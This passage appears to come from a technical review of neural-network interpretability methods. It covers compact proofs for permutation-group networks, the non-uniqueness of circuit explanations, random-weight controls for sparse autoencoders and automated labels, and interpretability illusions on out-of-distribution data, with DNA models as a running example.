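A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (b, b′), so a set of five vectors gives 25 neurons. When b and b′ are moved along with x and y, the contributions can be rewritten so that each neuron's output depends on a · (b − b′), which is zero if b and b′ are the same. These are the pairs in which u would have counted most heavily against the right answer. Other pairs lower the scores of wrong answers, and Wu and colleagues proved that for some representations, including the standard one, the right answer always scores highest.

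Both earlier observations follow from this. The numbers l, r and u are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They also stay constant on cosets, because all the permutations that move b′ to the same vector give the same r. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a neuron's list of values with both properties must come from a rho-set. The earlier teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had worked out precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

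The new account also explained why the networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starting points and found that they learned the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard. Both are four-dimensional, so they should have been about equally common if matrix size determined the frequency. But the smallest rho-set for the sign-standard has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard. Across all the representations, the networks more often learned those whose smallest rho-set had fewer vectors.

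### From explanation to guarantee

Wu and colleagues then tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had earlier developed with others. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right, with less computation than trying every input. If the explanation captures how the network works, it should make some of the checking unnecessary.

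The program that does this, called a verifier, first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer scores above the best wrong one. It then calculates an upper limit on how much smaller the real network's margin could be. If the idealised margin is 10, and the real network could score the right answer at most 4 points lower and any wrong answer at most 3 points higher, the right answer must still lead by at least 3 points. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs (x, y) for which the idealised margin is larger than this limit.

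The rho-set account saves time because of its symmetry. In a complete circuit, the score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so every pair of inputs has the same margin and the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. For m neurons and n permutations, trying every pair takes a number of steps proportional to mn³, while the verifier takes a number proportional to mn². With 128 neurons and 120 permutations, mn³ is about 221 million and mn² is about 1.8 million. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for trying every pair. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in steps because each of the verifier's steps involves more work.

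A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier checks the real weights against the idealised ones. A poor explanation leads to a large possible difference and so a low guarantee. Trying several versions of an explanation and keeping the best is therefore harmless. Wu and colleagues did this because their automatic method for finding the rho-sets was fragile.

### One hundred networks

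The test used 100 networks trained on S5 from different random starting points. Their average accuracy, measured by trying every pair of inputs, was 100 per cent. The coset account gave no useful accuracy guarantee for any network. The rho-set account guaranteed accuracy close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest.

The coset result is weak evidence against the coset explanation. Under that explanation, l and r cancel when the answer is in the coset, but it doesn't specify how large their sum should be otherwise, and it specifies only that u is smaller inside the coset than outside. The verifier had to assume the worst case wherever the explanation left something unspecified. The explanation also leaves out the bias, which is large in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore trained further networks without a bias, but still got no useful guarantee. They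 acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, as there is no fixed recipe for translating an informal explanation into a verifier. A guarantee of 0 per cent therefore means that the explanation, in the form tested, doesn't account for enough of the network, though the part it does describe could still be correct.

The rho-set account usually failed because a network's weights did not match it. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found two kinds of mismatch, which together affected 45 of the 100 networks. In some networks, the vector a differed from neuron to neuron. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs (b, b′), and may approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms. For the 55 networks with neither mismatch, the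 average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

All 100 networks showed both properties the earlier teams discovered. Testing for those properties would have suggested that researchers understood all 100 networks, when they did not understand 45 of them. The missing guarantees led Wu and colleagues to look for the faults. The account did no better on other groups. One of the faults appeared in 48 per cent of networks trained on S4 and 78 per cent of those trained on A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects.

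A high guarantee is much stronger evidence than passing an intervention test, because it covers every input and every weight, but it is also harder to get. Even for the networks they understood, Wu and colleagues could not turn their explanation into a meaningful limit on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

For a DNA model, the proof would need a different target, since nobody can list the right answer for every sequence. Wu and colleagues say that the method can in principle be used for any well-defined quantity. A proof might guarantee that a model's prediction changes by a certain amount whenever someone alters a particular motif. This is a claim about the model, so proving it doesn't require knowing the correct biological answers. The greater difficulty is that the verifier needs an explanation precise enough to rebuild the weights, and a label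 such as the earlier "Repeats of GU near the end of the sequence" doesn't determine any of them. Trying every input, which takes about two seconds for S5, is also infeasible for DNA, because a sequence of only 100 letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible versions.

### How many explanations fit one network

The three accounts of the permutation networks were largely compatible, but explanations of other networks may not be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters are uniquely determined by the data. They call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards.

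The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, with different intermediate steps. A network could test whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and output 1 if both conditions hold. Or it could test for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds.

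One common strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to assign a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

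The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. The researcher replaces these neurons' activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. More than one algorithm can pass this test, even though it is demanding because it involves intervening in the network instead of only observing it. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed perfectly, with each passing in at least one place.

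As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

These are toy networks, and real ones may be more constrained because they have to do many things at once. The same experiments partly support this, since networks trained on several logical operations had fewer explanations than those trained on one, although the effect levelled off after four. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

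Stricter standards could reduce the number of competing explanations. Both strategies allow an explanation to leave out most of the network, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring it to account for the parts it omits. A compact proof does something similar, because every weight that departs from the idealised network weakens the guarantee. This would probably eliminate many of the XOR explanations, but two different idealised networks could both be close enough to the real one to give a good guarantee.

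How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable if each helps to predict or control the network. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. A biologist who only wants to know when a DNA model will fail could use any explanation that predicts its failures. If she wants to treat the model's intermediate steps as hypotheses about the cell, she has to choose between explanations, because they give her different steps to look for in the laboratory.

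## Comparison with untrained networks and random features

Compact proofs and exhaustive searches are practical only for very small networks. Researchers can instead apply the same interpretability method to a trained network and an untrained one, which takes much less work, is practical at any size, and doesn't require them to understand the subject. The untrained network has the same structure as the trained one, but its weights are random numbers, so it can't have learned anything about grammar or binding sites. If its features score 0.87 and those of the trained network score 0.90, only the difference of 0.03 can be evidence of learned knowledge.

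### How a label gets its score

Automated labelling particularly needs such a control in an unfamiliar domain. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scored labels for SAE features of a language model as follows:

1. Choose 200 features at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 passages of text on which it fires most strongly.
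3. Ask a language model (they used GPT-4o-mini) for a short description of what the feature responds to.
4. Assemble a test set of 50 passages on which the feature fires, at varying strengths, and 50 random passages on which it doesn't.
5. Give a second copy of the language model the description and the 100 passages, and ask it to predict which ones make the feature fire.
6. Count the share of correct predictions. Guessing gives 0.5.

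In a variant called fuzzing, individual words in the passages are marked, and the task is to judge whether the feature fires on them. Both versions measure how well the description predicts when the feature fires. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe, so it will score well even if the network learned nothing about the word.

### Labels for an untrained language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

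- Before training: the random weights with which the model started.
- Fully randomised: every set of weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- Partly randomised: the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word at the input.
- Noise input: the trained weights, but with new random numbers in place of the embedding each time a word occurred. This version served as the control that should fail, because the model could no longer tell which word it was reading.

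Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUROC curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise-input version stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the trained and randomised versions about equally well in many settings. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had relatively low label scores, but the gap with the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the models where they tried it.

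One feature of the model before training fired on the word "papers". Its label correctly described the word's use for academic papers, court documents and other written material, although the model had learned nothing about documents. A feature of a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Readers can see from the passages that this label is wrong, but a biologist could not check a label for unfamiliar DNA in the same way.

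### Structure that comes from the input

Random weights can produce tidy features because the input is already tidy. Each word has a fixed embedding, even if its numbers are random, and any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, as in an SAE's reconstruction, where the mostly zero code z records which words or topics are present. A layer with random weights W turns this into

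Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD, but z is the same and still mostly zeros, so an SAE can find it much as it could before the layer. A real network also has nonlinear steps such as ReLU, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, the structure appeared to remain after these too.

The simulations also suggested that random networks add some sparsity. When the researchers passed structureless noise through a small random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output for structured inputs. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more in language models.

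An untrained DNA model could produce similar activations wherever TGACTCA occurs, because the input is the same each time. An SAE might then find a feature for this sequence, and the feature would match the catalogue entry for AP-1 even though the model had never been trained.

Earlier researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random networks in single-layer language models and in chess models. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data the way most words are. A biologist therefore can't use results from text to predict how high an untrained genome model would score.

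Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished the trained networks from the randomised ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, this spread increased from layer to layer, while features of the randomised models mostly kept responding to only one or a few words. Some features of the trained model fired on many different words and still had an accurate label, a combination that the randomised versions lacked. Spread alone would be misleading, since the noise-input version had a high spread but useless labels. Similarly, researchers could count the distinct short sequences that activate a DNA feature without knowing what any of those sequences do.

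### SAEs that learn only in part

Heap and colleagues randomised the network, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE to test whether good scores show that the SAE has found the network's features.

They began with artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, which nobody would know for a real network. They then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and compared each true feature with the closest SAE feature.

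When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them. TopK allows exactly the same number of active features for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit left it less room to find a different solution.

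In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Missing rare features adds little to the total error, so an SAE can fail to learn them and still reconstruct activations well. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a motif that occurs in only a few genes.

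The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real data. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but it did not have the same advantage on a real language model.

For the real model, Gemma 2, the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first had random feature directions that never changed. The second started with random directions and could adjust them only slightly. In the third, random weights determined what each feature responded to, and the SAE learned only each feature's firing threshold and direction.

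Two of the tests need some explanation. Probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and classifies new texts by that feature alone. Editing transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. The results for BatchTopK were:

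| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random responses | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the fully trained SAE with the best restricted SAE on each measure. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single restricted SAE did this well on all three. The SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 for labelling, although the paper's abstract gives 0.87.

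The editing score also has a high floor because it averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5. On another language model, Llama 3, one restricted SAE scored 0.49 despite explaining none of the variance, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. The 0.55 for fixed random directions is therefore poor, but the 0.73 for nearly random ones is still strong.

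That SAE's directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 starting directions lying that close to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start still has a learned part 0.6 times its length, which could point towards a real feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts the learned part to about 0.3, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

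The labelling result has a more serious problem, because a label's score depends on when the feature fires, and this SAE was free to learn that. The SAE with random responses is the better control for labels, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. The comparison of 0.88 with 0.90 is therefore good evidence that high label scores don't require well-matched directions, but it doesn't show that a feature with random responses would get a good label.

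Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main measurements with three random starts, at two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Measures that do notice training

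Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, made a similar comparison to that of Heap and colleagues. They trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia with 1 billion parameters, before and after the model's training, and found clearer differences:

| Measure | Needs annotations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with few features | Yes | Trained model clearly higher |
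| Removing an unwanted correlation | Yes | Trained model clearly higher |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | Yes | Random model higher |
| Preserving the model's predictions | No | Trained model clearly higher |
| Automated labelling | No | Trained model slightly higher |

The second test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers switch off the features most related to gender and see whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.

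In the third test, Karvonen and colleagues switch off the features for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. They advise against reading much into the random model's higher score, because its classifiers were less accurate to begin with and the test measures changes from that starting point. They designed the tests to compare SAEs on the same model, so comparing two models goes beyond the tests' intended use. They also note that they scored labels on whole passages instead of by fuzzing, which may explain some of the difference from Heap and colleagues' results.

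Classifiers trained directly on the activations, without an SAE, were 94 per cent accurate for the trained model and 84 per cent accurate for the random one. The words of a text can still be read from random activations, and the words alone are often enough to identify its topic or language. A biologist who gets 84 per cent accuracy from a probe on a genome model might therefore have got the same from an untrained model.

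Most of the tests that separated the two models need human-annotated examples. The exception replaces the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compares the network's predictions before and after. This test works in any domain, but it shows only that the SAE preserves something the model uses, without identifying it.

### Does almost every neuron have one job?

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that researchers can understand most single neurons without an SAE. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length on his blog, thezvi. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He apparently counts poles rather than whole neurons because a neuron's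 activation can be positive or negative, and each direction may have its own meaning.

Cammarata looks for one idea that unites everything a neuron responds to, and he counts small offshoots as part of the same function. In one of his examples, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another example is an image-model neuron that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had long cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now describes it as a detector of V shapes.

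Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a researcher used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but objects that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

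According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Cammarata himself calls the audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

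Some of his examples are more than a clever choice of words. One neuron fired on "pr", on strings of apparently random characters from web addresses, and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words. He could have found otherwise, which would have counted against the proposed meaning. The V-shape idea likewise fits its neuron, which responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

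Still, judges who look hard enough for a unifying idea may find one in almost any collection of examples. To measure how often this happens, researchers could show them the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, mixed together and presented as if they came from one. They could also include neurons from an untrained copy of the model. If the judges found one main job in 60 per cent of these cases, a result of 90 per cent for the trained model's neurons would mean much less than if they found one in 5 per cent. The "papers" feature suggests that an untrained network might score quite high, although that feature came from an SAE and single neurons may behave differently.

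These controls would be essential for a genome model, because a biologist can't translate an unfamiliar stretch of DNA into something recognisable. The judges would have to write a description from some of the stretches and use it to predict the neuron's response to others. They would also need to limit the description's length, since a long enough list of exceptions can fit any set of responses.

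### Controls for any domain

Researchers can build four kinds of control without knowing what a model should have learned:

- Random weights: train a new SAE or probe on an untrained copy of the network and repeat the whole test. The choice of random weights matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights matched the trained ones in size resembled the trained network more closely than the network before training did. It is safest to try both and compare the trained network with whichever scores higher. The same control works for protein features that appear to match known sites.
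- Shuffled data: train the network on sequences whose letters someone has put in random order. This keeps the share of each letter but destroys any motif. A score that survives shuffling reflects the composition of the sequences, not their order.
- Permuted labels: assign the annotations to the wrong stretches at random and repeat the test, including the search for the best feature. Suppose researchers use the same 50 binding sites and 50 ordinary stretches both to choose a feature and to score it. Among 73,728 features that fire at random, about three would classify at least 70 of the 100 correctly by luck. Researchers can also test each automated label on another feature's examples, which exposes vague ones. For a feature that fired on the letters "lat", the labelling model in Heap and colleagues' study offered "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".
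- A simple statistic: try to get the same result from something anyone can calculate without the network, such as the share of G and C in a DNA sequence, the length of a protein or the average activity of a gene. If the statistic does as well as the network's activations, the test gives no reason to credit the network with anything more.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend using the same data and settings for the control as for the real test, repeating both with several random starts, and reporting the gap separately for each measure. A large gap is good evidence that the result depends on training, but a network also learns the flaws in its training data. A DNA model could learn to recognise the sequencing adapter AGATCGGAAGAGC from badly cleaned sequences, and a feature for it could pass all four controls.

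## Explanations applied to data they were not built on

All four controls use a single collection of data. An explanation that passes them may still fail on data from another species, tissue or laboratory, even if the model keeps working there.

A hypothetical DNA model predicts how active a gene is from the number of copies of a motif nearby and their distance from the gene. Researchers study the model on bacterial genes, where the distance hardly varies, and conclude that it counts motifs. This explanation predicts the model's output on those genes almost perfectly. In human genes, the distance varies a lot. The model still predicts activity well because it uses both quantities, but the explanation no longer predicts the model's output.

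An explanation can also stay faithful while the model's accuracy falls. Suppose a hospital that tags every image starts using one of the X-ray models that relied on a hospital tag. The explanation "this model relies on the tag" still predicts the model's answers, but many of those answers are now wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure both the explanation's faithfulness and the model's accuracy on the new data.

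### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a label based on a neuron's strongest examples can depend on which dataset the examples come from. One neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, seemed to mean different things in different datasets. Within a single dataset, such a neuron can seem to represent one simple concept when it responds to something much more complex. They found the same for weighted sums of neurons, which is the form many proposed features take.

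They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. For example, a neuron might respond to both dates of birth and song titles. In an encyclopaedia, the 20 sentences that activate it most might all give dates of birth, while in a set of questions about music they might all name songs. Each list would look consistent, but a label based on either one would be incomplete.

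The 2024 paper *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* gives two reasons why its study might avoid the illusion. It examined neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than general-purpose neurons. It also used The Pile, a text collection assembled from many smaller ones, and the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of these. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text. Biologists could make a similar check by counting the species and laboratories represented in a DNA feature's strongest examples.

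### Balanced brackets

A more exact explanation can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on sequences of balanced brackets. They then simplified part of each model, a common way to make a network easier to understand, and compared the simplified copy with the original.

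The models had to predict which closing bracket comes next. Each opening bracket increases the depth by one, and each closing bracket reduces it by one. In the sequence `[ ( { [ ] }`, the depth reaches 4 at the second `[` and falls to 2 after the `}`. The most recent opening bracket at depth 2 is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

Each model had two layers. The first appeared to calculate the depth, and the second used it to find the matching bracket. The second layer did this by comparing 32 numbers for the current position with 32 numbers for each earlier position, then reading mostly from the position that matched best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

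- Fewer dimensions: keep only the few directions that account for most of the variation in these numbers across 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering: replace each list of numbers with the nearest of a small set of typical lists.
- Single focus: read only from the position that matches best. This needs no data.

The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. The "structure" of a sequence is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type.

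| Test sequences | Original model | Copy with fewer dimensions | Copy with single focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | All correct | Almost always agrees with the original, even with 4 dimensions | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly all correct | Often disagrees | Close match |
| Greater depth | About 75% correct | Less accurate than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

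The copies with fewer dimensions or clusters kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost detail about the exact depth. In the example above, a copy that confused depth 2 with depth 4 would read from the second `[` and predict `]`. The coarse information was enough for the familiar structures. At depths beyond 10, the original model may also have used extra directions, which an analysis of shallower sequences would discard.

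The single-focus copy was misleading in the opposite direction, because it made the model look better at handling deep sequences than it was. On these sequences, the original sometimes gave most weight to the right bracket but also read from others, and made a mistake. In those cases, the copy read only from the right bracket and got the answer right.

The familiar sequences were also short, with at most 30 brackets, so length could have explained part of the gap. To check this, Friedman and colleagues tested new structures of similar length, and the copies still diverged. A fresh random sample from the training data's source gave nearly the same results as the longer new structures, because almost every new sequence has a new structure. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have exposed the failure on new structures, but finding the single-focus copy's error required deeper sequences.

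The researchers repeated the comparison with larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Copies with fewer dimensions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code, but deeper nesting in Java had no clear effect on agreement. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for words that appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in another language. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, so an average over all characters would partly hide the problem. These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

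### A faithfulness score can rise for the wrong reason

To check an explanation on new data, researchers need a score that means the same thing there as on the original data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested two common scores for attribution. They trained BERT to classify reviews from one source and applied it to reviews from others. They expected the explanations to become less faithful, but in many cases the scores went up.

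Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when someone removes the words that an attribution method ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how much confidence remains with only those words. Both scores are divided by the confidence the model loses when the input is empty. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the full text, 0.6 without the top words, 0.7 with only the top words and 0.5 with no text. Comprehensiveness is (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, and sufficiency is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each score over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

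They also scored words chosen at random. These are the comprehensiveness scores for a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, with words ranked by an attribution method called DeepLift:

| Test data | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

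DeepLift's raw faithfulness score rose on film reviews, but its advantage over choosing words at random did not change. The score probably rose because the model's predictions were easier to disturb on unfamiliar text, so removing almost any words had a larger effect.

Some methods did worse than choosing words at random. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random words scored 0.27, while attention weights alone, which show how much weight the model gives each word, scored 0.22. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients beat the random baseline in every comparison. Chrysostomou and Aletras advise using an attribution method on new data only if it beats random attribution there, and treating a larger advantage as a sign of greater faithfulness.

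### SAEs trained on foreign text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that an SAE learns unreliable features when it is trained on text foreign to the model. They therefore trained each model's SAE on text that the model itself had generated from an empty prompt.

They first measured stability by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting points. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, the SAEs shared 29 per cent of their features when trained on text the model had generated, 22 per cent when trained on either of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13 per cent when trained on a third, FLAN. The figure was 23 per cent for text generated by a smaller Pythia model, even though both models had learned from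 the same data.

The results for the smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model were much less clear. Its own text and two of the instruction collections all gave about 71 per cent, and only FLAN was lower, at 61 per cent. Each figure comes from only two random starts, so small differences mean little.

In five other models, though, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared fewer features with each other than SAEs trained on web text from The Pile. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned, while the text the models generated covered too little of it. Shared features are also limited evidence that SAEs describe the model, because two SAEs can learn the same feature even if the model doesn't use it.

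SAEs trained on generated text did better on some other measures. When Cho and colleagues classified text using SAEs' reconstructed activations, the SAEs trained on generated text gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than one percentage point. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", which the team defines as features that fire on more than 10 per cent of random word sequences. Such features were rare with any training text. In the largest model, they made up 0.42 per cent of the 16,384 features (roughly 68) in the SAE trained on generated text and about 0.54 per cent (roughly 89) in those trained on web text.

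Cho and colleagues suggest using the method in biology, where data can be expensive. A DNA model that predicts the next letter could generate sequences cheaply, but its output might contain few examples of a rare motif that the model detects well. The researchers also did not check whether individual features were interpretable.

### Adapting a feature dictionary

Researchers may have to use an existing SAE on new data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* how the SAE's dictionary, its list of feature directions, can become misaligned with the model. The SAE learns the directions the model uses on its training data, but the model may use others on new data.

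Suppose the dictionary contains only one direction, all the old activations lie along it, and the new activations lie along a direction 30 degrees away. For a new activation of length 1, the dictionary can reproduce a part of length 0.87 but not the perpendicular part of length 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25.

With many directions, Lim and colleagues compare the space spanned by the dictionary's main directions with the space the model mainly uses on the new data. They write Π for the matrix that projects activations onto a space, and define the faithfulness gap as

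Δ = ‖Π(new data) − Π(dictionary)‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, Δ² is 0.5. They prove that the avoidable part of the projection error lies between two multiples of Δ², so closing the gap removes that error.

The method first rotates the dictionary to match the directions used on the new data, then adjusts individual features to reconstruct the new activations better. The part of the SAE that determines when each feature fires stays the same. The adaptation needs about 2,000 activations and no annotations, and took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters.

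Researchers tested the method on web text from after the models' training, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. They removed the 32 most important features, measured how far the predicted word's score fell, and divided that by the fall from removing all features. The ratio can exceed 1 because some features lower the word's score.

With GPT-2's SAE on financial filings, this measure was 0.667 without adaptation, 0.797 after retraining the SAE on the filings, and 0.809 with the new method. Retraining was slightly better than the new method for Pythia on recent web text, at 1.681 compared with 1.677. On Llama 3.1, a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the improvement over the unadapted SAE was very small, from 0.789 to 0.794.

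The researchers also tried each step separately on GPT-2 with the misleading prompts. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs a layer's output from its input.

| Adaptation | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjustment only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the features much less useful for explaining predictions. The gap is therefore a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness directly. The main comparisons also lack a baseline of randomly chosen features, and Chrysostomou and Aletras's results suggest that such a baseline is necessary on new data.

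Adaptation doesn't correct labels either. A feature fires on the same inputs before and after adaptation, so a label written from the old data could still miss much of what activates the feature in the new data. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged activations don't guarantee that features keep their meaning or effects.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Interpretable models seem to avoid the problem because the explanation is part of the computation. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested models that first select some words and then classify the text from those alone, so a reader can be certain which words the classifier received, wherever the text came from. On new data, these models were about as accurate as models that read the full text.

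A concept bottleneck model offers a similar assurance about its named concepts, but other information can leak through them. Suppose a model that identifies birds scores the concept "webbed feet" from 0 to 1, giving 0.97 to birds with webbed feet photographed at sea and 0.93 to those photographed on lakes. Both values mean "yes", but the final step can learn that values above 0.95 usually belong to gulls and lower ones to ducks. The background then affects the answer even though it isn't a named concept.

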